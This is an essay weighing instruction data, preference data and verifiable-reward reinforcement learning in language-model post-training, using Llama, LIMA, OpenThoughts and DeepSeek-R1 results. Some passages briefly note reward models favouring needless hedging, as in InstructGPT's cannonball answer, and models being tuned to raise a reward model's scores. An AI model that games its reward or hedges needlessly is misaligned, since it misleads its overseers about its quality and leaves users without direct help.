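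For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, picked one and marked how much better it was. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict. The reward models' accuracy was still rising as the last batches came in. This is probably the best evidence in the Llama 2 work that more comparisons would still have helped, even after a million.

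### What changed over five rounds

As Meta collected more comparisons, it trained five successive versions of the chat model (RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5). Through the fourth version, it relied entirely on rejection sampling from the 70B model and trained the smaller models on the selected answers. It then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, which updates the model after each batch of answers.

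The third version, however, was worse than earlier versions at making the lines of a poem rhyme. Meta had trained it only on samples from the second version, and largely fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier rounds.

Meta measured how often its reward models scored answers from each version of Llama 2 Chat above ChatGPT's, using 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. From the third version on, Llama 2 Chat won more than half the time on both sets. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on Meta's comparisons may well favour a model tuned to raise its scores, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge. The win rates were lower with GPT-4, but the last version still won more than 60% of the time.

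Human raters found the two models more evenly matched. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, they preferred the finished 70B model to ChatGPT 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called 31.5% ties. Excluding ties, the 70B model won about 53% of comparisons. The prompts did not include coding or reasoning. The comparison also does not measure how much the model improved after SFT, so the evidence for steady improvement across the rounds comes mainly from machine judges. The evidence that the model improved is convincing, but the size of the improvement is not well established.

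The rejection sampling also makes the gains harder to attribute. When Llama 2 Chat passed ChatGPT on Meta's own measure, it had learned from human comparisons only by imitating answers chosen by a reward model trained on those comparisons. This supports the value of human judgements, but it doesn't show that a model must learn from them through reinforcement learning or through a loss that includes the rejected answer.

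### Why judging might beat writing

Touvron and colleagues admit that many of them had at first preferred written examples, because a full answer carries a denser signal than a choice between two answers. Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for instability. They give two arguments for changing their minds, both of which Scialom repeated in a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast.

One argument for this view is that people can recognise answers they could not have written. Scialom says he is terrible at writing haiku, but can read two and say which he prefers. A model that learns only by imitation is limited by the skill of its best annotators, but one that learns from people's choices between its attempts can get useful feedback on answers that no annotator would have written. Touvron and colleagues hypothesise that RLHF fundamentally drives the superior writing of language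 models, but they have no experiment that isolates its effect.

The other argument is that SFT teaches a model to copy annotators' mistakes along with their good work. Annotators vary, and even good ones are sometimes careless. Scialom compares SFT to learning from doctors' diagnoses. Most are right, but a model that imitates them all will also learn to be wrong sometimes. A doctor who sees a good diagnosis beside a bad one can usually tell which is better, so training on comparisons can teach the model to avoid the bad ones.

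A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are bad, and a judge who sees one good answer and one bad one picks the good one 80% of the time. If answers are paired at random, both are bad in 0.25% of pairs and exactly one is bad in 9.5%. The judge picks the bad answer in a fifth of those mixed pairs, so about 2.2% of the chosen answers are bad. If the model learned to write exactly like the chosen answers, a second round would bring the figure below 1%. SFT on the original answers would leave it at 5%, however many examples the developer collected.

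How much preference data helps depends on how accurately the judge compares answers. If the judge guesses, the share of bad answers never falls. Real judges fall between guessing and perfect accuracy, and they do better when the answers differ more. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotators in 80.7% of pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% of pairs where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Comparisons should therefore be good at removing plainly bad answers and much less reliable at turning a good answer into an excellent one. The argument that preference data reduces mistakes looks stronger than the hope that it leads to superhuman writing.

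Judges can also introduce faults. OpenAI told its contractors to reward modesty about uncertain claims and suspected that its reward model learned to score hedged answers higher as a result. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved.

A developer could also remove the tail of bad responses by deleting poor examples from the instruction data, but choosing which examples to delete is effectively a preference judgement. If anything, this objection broadens the claim for preference data, because some of the credit for well-filtered instruction sets then belongs to the judgements used to filter them.

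Scialom was less sure about code, where one can often check whether an answer is right. He said the usual intuition is to have people write correct programs and train on those. He suspected that comparisons still work better in general, because programmers make mistakes and comparisons are cheaper to collect, but he called it an open research question.

### What "100% to RLHF" means

Scialom told Latent Space that he had started Llama 2 with millions of dollars for annotation and a conventional plan to buy another 100,000 written answers and a few comparisons. He wanted the comparisons mostly because everyone else was collecting them. A few weeks in, an evaluation showed that the model beat the annotators on most prompts. He first suspected that the annotators were bad, but after looking at the answers he decided that the model was good. The Llama 2 paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that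 the model's answers were "often competitive" with the annotators'.

Scialom gave his famous answer to a question that Lambert had asked the hosts to pass on. Lambert wanted to know how much of the improvement in post-training Scialom attributed to RLHF and how much to instruction tuning, and how he prioritised between them. Scialom checked that the host meant supervised annotation versus preference annotation, then replied "100% to RLHF".

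Scialom can't have meant this literally as an answer to the first part. It would mean that instruction data contributed nothing, and he immediately explained why Llama 2 needed it. The model had to be passable at chat before its answers were worth comparing, and that took about 10,000 written examples.

If Scialom was answering the second part of the question, his view is about where to spend money on annotators once a model can chat. Lambert reported it this way in Interconnects, writing that Scialom would put "100%" of his alignment data budget into preferences. Scialom's check about annotation makes this the more natural reading, although he did not mention a budget in his answer.

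One reading can easily be true when the other is false. The first 10,000 instruction examples might produce most of the improvement from a base model to an assistant, while the next 10,000 add almost nothing. A developer in that position should spend the rest of the budget on preference data, but it would still be wrong to credit preference data with all of the improvement. Scialom had millions of dollars to spend, so his remark is useful testimony about where the next dollar should go, but it is poor evidence about how much of the total improvement came from each kind of data.

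### Lambert's advice to open developers

For years Lambert had repeated a rule of thumb of 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences. He derived it from InstructGPT and other early RLHF work. By 2024 he thought the details of that work were out of date but its general direction was still right.

Lambert said so in an Interconnects post describing a newer recipe, based on Llama 3.1, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Apple's foundation models. The recipe assumes, among other things, that models can write better demonstrations than people and that RLHF "can scale far further than instruction tuning". Lambert complained that far too many open developers were trying to scale instruction data, which is easy to generate and simple to use, while industry treated it as a starting point. By his account, the leading laboratories by then still needed people only for the preference data in their pipelines.

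Lambert's evidence is mostly that successful companies had settled on similar methods. Llama 2 went through five rounds of preference tuning, Llama 3.1 through six, and Nemotron through four after two rounds of SFT. These choices deserve serious attention because the teams could run experiments that outsiders could not afford. But Lambert thinks the number of rounds is largely a practical matter, since vendors deliver comparisons in batches and small training runs let a team catch problems early. He also did not know whether the gains would reach a limit. When asked how much preference data was enough, Scialom could say only that the returns were "not plateauing yet". Neither man published a curve showing that gains from instruction data level off while preference data keeps helping.

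Apple found that the best model after instruction tuning is not always the best after RLHF, which complicates any attempt to draw such a curve. When choosing which SFT model to train further, it also generated several answers per prompt and checked how highly a reward model scored the best of them. A model whose answers are mediocre on average but sometimes excellent has more to gain from preference training. Developers who choose instruction data by benchmark scores straight after SFT may therefore choose badly and underrate what preference data could add.

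Lambert expected the next generation of models to reset post-training practice, and he gave his advice just before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became a separate, standard stage. In his later book, he calls preference data the "engine" of preference tuning and RLHF, and finds it hard to replace. This claim is about one stage of training, and does not establish how much that stage contributes to the whole.

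### Preferences inside Llama 3's instruction data

Meta relied heavily on preference data in post-training Llama 3, but the gains from that data are hard to isolate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a loop that Meta ran six times. Annotators compared answers from the latest models, and Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Meta then used the reward model for rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts and combined the selected answers with other synthetic data for SFT. Next, it applied DPO, mainly to the newest comparisons because they were closest to on-policy. The improved model produced the answers for the next round.

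Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions. It discarded comparisons in which annotators saw only a slight difference, which makes sense because the Llama 2 reward models had done poorly on such comparisons.

The instruction data in this loop depended on preferences from the start. Scialom explained that Meta could have paid people to write new starting answers for Llama 3, but expected those answers to be worse than Llama 2's. So it had the final, preference-tuned Llama 2 answer the prompts. He said Llama 3's post-training contained almost no answers written by people.

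Llama 3's first SFT stage therefore passed on some of the benefit of the previous generation's comparisons, as distillation from a preference-tuned model generally does. This strengthens the case for preference data, because some of its effect looks like a gain from instruction data. But there is less reason to collect more comparisons, since a developer with access to a preference-tuned model can get part of the benefit by training on that model's written answers.

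Even Llama 3's preference stage included some imitation. Annotators often edited the answer they had chosen, and the reward model learned to rank the edited version above the original. Scialom saw this as a way to combine the two kinds of data. If both answers to a coding question are wrong, choosing the less bad one teaches the model little, but a corrected program gives it a good example to imitate. Meta also added an SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop those answers from becoming less likely during training.

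The topics of the two datasets suggest a division of labour.

| Kind of data | Share of human comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Code | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| Exam-like questions | Not listed separately | 8.1% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| Long context | Not listed separately | 0.1% |

Code, reasoning, tools and exam-like questions made up about 44% of the SFT examples in Meta's main mix, while code, reasoning and tools made up about 13% of the preference comparisons. The categories don't match exactly, and a small share of a large dataset can still matter. But Meta seems to have relied on annotators' preferences mainly for general conversation, and on instruction data for much of the technical skill.

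For code, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for SFT. Training the 405B model on its own unchecked solutions did not help and sometimes made it worse, so Meta ran the programs, had the model revise those that failed and kept only the ones that passed. Testing the programs made this data useful without the need for annotators' preferences.

### The missing comparison

Llama 2 is central to the case for preference data, but Meta never compared equal spending on preference data and instruction data. It stopped buying written answers, started buying comparisons, and saw the model improve as it did so. To learn which was the better use of money, Meta would have had to spend the same amount on more written answers, perhaps from more skilled writers or on harder problems, and train another model on them for comparison.

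Meta's annotators wrote prompts as they went along, so each batch of comparisons added new prompts to train on as well as judgements. Some of the gain may come from that wider range of prompts. Having a control group write answers to the same prompts would have separated the value of the prompts from that of the judgements.

Touvron and colleagues call reinforcement learning highly effective for its cost and time. Their experience makes a strong case that a developer with a competent chat model and annotators who write no better than the model should switch to comparisons. It doesn't show how early to switch, or what to do with a budget of thousands of examples instead of a million, as most open developers have. Academic groups have since run equal-budget experiments at that smaller scale.

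## The view that instruction data does most of the work

People who credit instruction data with most of the gains from post-training make two claims. One is that a small, well-chosen set is enough to turn a good base model into an assistant. The other is that a very large set builds skills such as mathematics and programming. The claims imply opposite approaches to how much data to collect, and some of the evidence for one counts against the other. A supporter of preference data can also accept the first claim, as Scialom did.

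### A thousand good examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for small sets in *LIMA*. They trained the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with the plain SFT loss and no preference tuning. Stack Exchange supplied 400 of the examples, wikiHow 200, and a Reddit forum for short fiction 150. Another 50 came from an existing research collection, and the researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent style.

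The experiment tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. They preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

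The result against DaVinci003 got the most attention because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF. But LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Zhou and colleagues didn't try preference tuning on LIMA, so they didn't measure how much it would have improved the model.

LIMA's smaller experiments are better evidence that quantity matters little for chat. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold did not improve a 7B model's replies, as judged by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by about half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

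LIMA also involved human preference judgements. Each Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 from users' votes. The researchers also picked the final version of the model by hand, because the usual automatic measure got worse as the answers got better. This human selection is part of the reason a thousand examples were enough.

### Prompting instead of training

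Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no training. Their method, URIAL, puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question, made up of a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges. The base model then continues the text. GPT models scored the answers to 1,000 requests on helpfulness, clarity, safety and other qualities, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

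| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Developer's trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | Not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

Lin and colleagues studied what post-training had changed by checking how highly the base model ranked each token in answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The big differences were mostly near the start of an answer, in words such as "However" and "Thank" and in refusals. Facts mostly appeared where the two models' predictions matched.

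These percentages probably make post-training look more superficial than it is. At each position, the base model predicted the next token from the chat model's answer so far, so it never had to produce the earlier tokens itself. Some tokens also matter more than others. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and any one of them could determine whether the model refuses a request or gets a sum wrong.

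URIAL also drew on preference tuning. Lin and colleagues wrote their three sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, whose frequent use of lists they attributed to its reward model, and took their description of the assistant from Llama 2 Chat. URIAL therefore shows that a strong base model can adopt an assistant's style from a page or two of text, once someone else has worked out what that style should be. The researchers thought that mathematics, code and interactive agents might still need training.

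### What more examples add

Chat comparisons may be a poor place to look for the benefits of more data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on one task at a time, with increasing amounts of data, and scored them on standard benchmarks. The scores roughly followed a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

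Here $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. A larger $b$ means slower growth. The table shows what the curves imply with the published constants for Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Largest training set | $b$ | Fitted score at 100 examples | Fitted score at full size | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
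| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 7.66 | 36 | 62 | 35% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 2,700 | 7.77 | 21 | 32 | 34% |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 23.43 | 33 | 40 | 10% |
| Precise instructions (IFEval), Conifer data | 5,000 | 11.90 | 46 | 64 | 21% |
| Precise instructions (IFEval), Dolly data | 15,000 | 21.12 | 38 | 49 | 12% |

More data helped on every task, but by very different amounts. Code improved slowly for Llama 3 8B and much faster for the weaker Llama 2 7B. On IFEval, 5,000 examples from Conifer, which resemble the test, improved scores more than 15,000 from Dolly, which don't. Zhou and colleagues were right that the choice of examples matters a great deal.

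The power law is best read as a rough summary of the range tested. The GSM8K curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it has to flatten before that. The SubQA test had only 100 questions. In a separate comparison, Llama 3 8B scored 36% after 1,000 examples, where the curve gives 28%.

That comparison also helps explain why LIMA looked so good. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA model answered 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions correctly, and the mathematics model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same questions, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%. A judge so strongly influenced by presentation could easily miss the benefit of more data.

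GPT-4o then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. LIMA's hypothesis therefore seems about right for format, but too strong when applied to reasoning skill.

It is also too strong when applied to knowledge. In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. The base model then correctly answered 65% of direct questions about the events and 37% of questions that needed a further step. A version that had first been fine-tuned on multi-step questions containing no news scored 81% and 55%. Hallucination remained a problem, but SFT had prepared the model to learn and use new facts.

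A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the skill was already in the base model and the examples only brought it out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this idea measurable, using the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of a model. A few kilobytes, about a page or two of text, were enough for strong results in mathematics, translation and instruction following. But reaching strong performance from pretraining alone often took megabytes or gigabytes, while after post-training it took less than a kilobyte. Pretraining may well supply the ability in some sense, but if it takes a gigabyte to bring out, the person using the model is not much better off than if the ability were missing.

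### How large sets could teach skills

The case for very large instruction sets rests on the worked steps in their answers. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. Training on the answer "72" alone pushes the model to produce it in one step, while training on a solution that first finds 24 for May and then adds 48 raises the probability of each step. On a new problem, a model trained on such solutions writes down its first result and can use it in the next step.

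Code works similarly, since the answer is a program and the model learns to write each line based on the lines before it. For tool use, an example shows a request, a correctly formatted call to a calculator or search engine, the result, and an answer that uses the result. A model can learn from many such examples when and how to call a tool.

People rarely write out millions of solutions in this much detail, so developers distil them from stronger models. In 2023, there was serious doubt about whether a model trained this way gains the stronger model's ability or just copies its style.

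### The objection that imitation copies style

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

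Scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, by contrast, stayed flat or fell as the researchers added conversations to the training data. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13B model's score dropped from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards in 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best model gave a tidy list of differences that resembled ChatGPT's but was wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors.

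Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models. They thought that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks by imitation would take a dataset closer in size to pretraining data. Their results fit LIMA's hypothesis quite well, and so weaken any argument that uses LIMA to justify collecting millions of examples.

Imitation could still improve performance on a specific task if the data covered that task. Training the 13B model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT, written to resemble Natural Questions, raised its score from 20 to 27. Later work on reasoning used much the same idea with far more data.

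### What full reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, often long and with false starts and checks. Once developers could see the traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1, they could train smaller models on the working as well as the answers. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did this in *OpenThoughts*, with four public releases, each producing a 7B model. The table gives the models' scores in percent on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

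| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The rise isn't all due to size, because the recipe also changed each time. The last set was a fifth larger than the one before, but the AIME 2025 score went up by 14.6 points. When Guha and colleagues held each recipe fixed and increased the data from 316 to 31,600 examples, the scores still rose clearly with size. Other groups had meanwhile revived the small-data idea for reasoning with s1 and LIMO, two sets of about 1,000 hard problems each. Guha and colleagues trained the same student model on each of these sets and on OpenThoughts3, and OpenThoughts3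 gave better results than both.

The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, was trained only with SFT on the traces and averaged 55.3 over 12 benchmarks. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 42.9. Two models trained with reinforcement learning, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9 and 51.6. The models had different starting points, so these scores don't cleanly compare the methods, but SFT alone clearly produced a strong 7B model. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) also reports strong results from distillation, with a model trained on traces from a single teacher scoring 84.3 on AIME 2024 and 72.2 on AIME 2025.

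The OpenThoughts3 recipe is based on more than 1,000 smaller experiments, some with surprising results. Drawing code questions from the best two sources scored about five points higher on average than mixing 16. Asking the teacher model for 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the set, so 1.2 million examples needed only around 75,000 questions. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of the benchmarks.

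Removing doubtful answers did not help in mathematics. Training on 31,600 answers that a GPT model had verified gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for the same number chosen at random. This is some evidence against Scialom's argument that SFT suffers because it copies mistakes. Perhaps a long trace with a wrong final answer still contains mostly useful steps. The argument may hold better for short answers, where a mistake makes up more of what the model learns.

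These results largely answer Gudibande and colleagues on mathematics and code. The benchmarks check final answers, so an authoritative tone can't raise the score. Style and ability are also harder to separate in reasoning than in chat, because a writing habit such as going back to check a result changes which answers are correct. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning may be less superficial than the changes in wording that Lin and colleagues found.

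Their broader warning still partly holds. The data in OpenThoughts3 covers mathematics, code and science, the same subjects as most of the tests, which fits the finding that imitation works when it is targeted. The imitation also took a lot of data. If the traces averaged 5,000 tokens, the set would contain about 6 billion, 40 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. And OpenThinker3 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek's distilled model (10.2 against 12.4) on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Traces seem much better for teaching a model to work through a problem than for supplying facts it lacks.

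Distillation also needs a teacher that can already reason. DeepSeek-R1 learned much of its skill through reinforcement learning, so instruction data can be an excellent way to pass on an ability that another method first produced.

### What should happen without preference tuning

If large instruction sets produce most of the gains from post-training, a developer should be able to skip preference tuning and lose little performance on tasks with right answers. A worked solution already shows the model which steps to take, so a judgement that one solution is better than another adds little. Anyone who takes "100% to RLHF" literally should instead expect performance to drop sharply without preference tuning.

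OpenThinker3 fits the prediction, since it did well with no preference stage after training on reasoning traces. The developers of Rufus-Air also concluded that SFT does more than prepare a model for later stages. But this support is indirect. Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already made into an assistant, so it may have kept some benefit from earlier preference tuning.

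A proper test of this view would give one base model the same SFT, with and without a preference stage, and score both versions on whether their answers to mathematics and coding problems are correct. If the view is right, the two versions should score nearly the same. The version without preference tuning could still do much worse in open-ended chat without contradicting the view, because chat has no worked solutions to copy and judges reward tone and presentation.

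## The view that checkable rewards and the base model matter more than either

Instruction data and preference data may both matter less than the base model a developer starts from. On this view, pretraining supplies most of the ability and post-training draws it out. Since 2025, the best method for drawing out ability in mathematics and code has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs neither worked answers nor preferences. The claims about the base model and RLVR are separate, because a strong base model might respond just as well to demonstrations, and RLVR might teach skills that the base model lacked.

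### The elicitation account

Lambert urged open developers in 2024 to take preferences more seriously, then made the case for the base model in early 2025. His Interconnects post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares a language model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year on aerodynamics and other systems, and the best teams gain more within a season than from one chassis to the next. In this comparison, the base model is the chassis, and post-training extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already in the base model.

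His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model from Ai2. Ai2 raised the model's average on a set of post-training evaluations from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, without changing most of the pretraining.

The example fits the elicitation account and the rival account equally well. The base model stayed mostly the same, so the 13 points came from what Ai2 did afterwards, as a believer in post-training data would predict. A test of the base model's importance would apply the same post-training to a weak base model and a strong one. Lambert also counts "mid-training", the high-quality data that developers add near the end of pretraining, as part of post-training, and he doesn't say how many points came from each change. OLMoE shows that the first version could have performed much better, but not whether the second version drew out skills the base model already had or taught it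 new ones.

Lambert agrees with LIMA that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but he rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning can get a base model to reason at length and score higher on many reasoning tests. One objection is that developers have taught models mathematics with very large instruction sets. Training on more of OpenMathInstruct 2, for example, kept improving scores up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert replies that most of the gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can produce far higher scores. He concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to tell when a skill is new. This makes the account difficult to refute, because a supporter can attribute almost any success to an ability the base model already had.

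### RLVR on one problem

To train a model on the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips, a developer needs a worked solution for SFT but only the problem and its answer, 72, for RLVR.

The model writes several solutions to the problem, with enough randomness that they differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes sampling 16 per question. A program then finds the final answer in each solution, usually in a box specified in the prompt, and compares it with the correct answer, 72. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

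DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), next compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of solution $i$, $G$ is the number of solutions, and $A_i$ is the solution's advantage. If four of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has more weight in the update. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

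The update makes every token in the right solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. Then the updated model writes new solutions and the cycle repeats. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches 72 by faulty reasoning gets the same credit as a sound one.

DeepSeek's prompts included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Checkers can also take work to build. When DeepSeek prepared programming data from two competition sites that do not publish their tests, it had a model write test generators, discarded tests that correct submissions failed, and from the rest kept those that incorrect submissions failed.

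### R1-Zero, and why DeepSeek added instruction data

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model with this method and no SFT. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek estimates that the computing for the run cost $202,000, not counting the base model. At Lambert's prices, that would buy between 10,000 and 40,000 human comparisons.

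This is the best single result for the third position, but only the post-training was free of demonstrations. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. It says this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Its early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B model brought no meaningful gain on AIME. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning models, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. A small model can therefore improve a good deal without reasoning traces in its pretraining, though this one ended far below R1-Zero.

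R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in further stages. The table shows their scores on AIME, on IFEval's precise instructions, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges open-ended answers.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
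| R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | SFT of the base model on thousands of readable reasoning examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | RLVR, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RLVR, with preference-based rewards near the end | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

RLVR produced the mathematics score, and the later stages barely improved on it. A few thousand examples produced most of the gain in instruction following, which is consistent with LIMA. The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points but AIME by only 1.7. That stage combined several kinds of reward, so the gains can't all be attributed to preferences, but the pattern suggests that preferences mattered mostly for open-ended answers.

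The Dev3 row complicates the claim that instruction data matters less. DeepSeek trained Dev3 from the base model with SFT alone, and it matched R1-Zero in mathematics. About 600,000 of its training examples were correct reasoning solutions sampled from the model that had been through RLVR. DeepSeek selected them by rejection sampling, using a check for correctness instead of a preference reward model.

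DeepSeek also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. For comparison, it ran RLVR on the 32B Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps.

| 32B model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR on the base model | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

For an open developer with a modest budget, this comparison may matter more than R1-Zero. Once someone else has a strong reasoning model, copying its solutions is cheaper than rediscovering them and gives better results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, similarly recommends doing as much as possible with SFT, which is cheap and stable, and saving reinforcement learning for what SFT can't do.

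### Whether RLVR adds ability

If post-training only draws out existing ability, the base model should already be able to solve the problems that RLVR seems to teach it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models on one try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics set, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this, since the base model produced at least one solution with correct working for 24 of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve.

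*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning fixed 29 GSM8K problems that the model had got wrong, but the model solved all 29 within 64 tries even without reinforcement learning.

These results support elicitation, but they understate the gain. A model that solves a problem on 5% of its tries has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. Training that raises the 5% to 80% therefore hardly changes pass@64, but most users ask only once, and for them the model goes from usually wrong to usually right.

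Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR, could extend the range of problems a model solves. This favours instruction data, at least when the data comes from a stronger model.

Some evidence also suggests that RLVR can build new skills. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that seem to appear only during training. But some respond to stock phrases such as "we can write", so they may reflect a new way of setting out solutions more than new reasoning.

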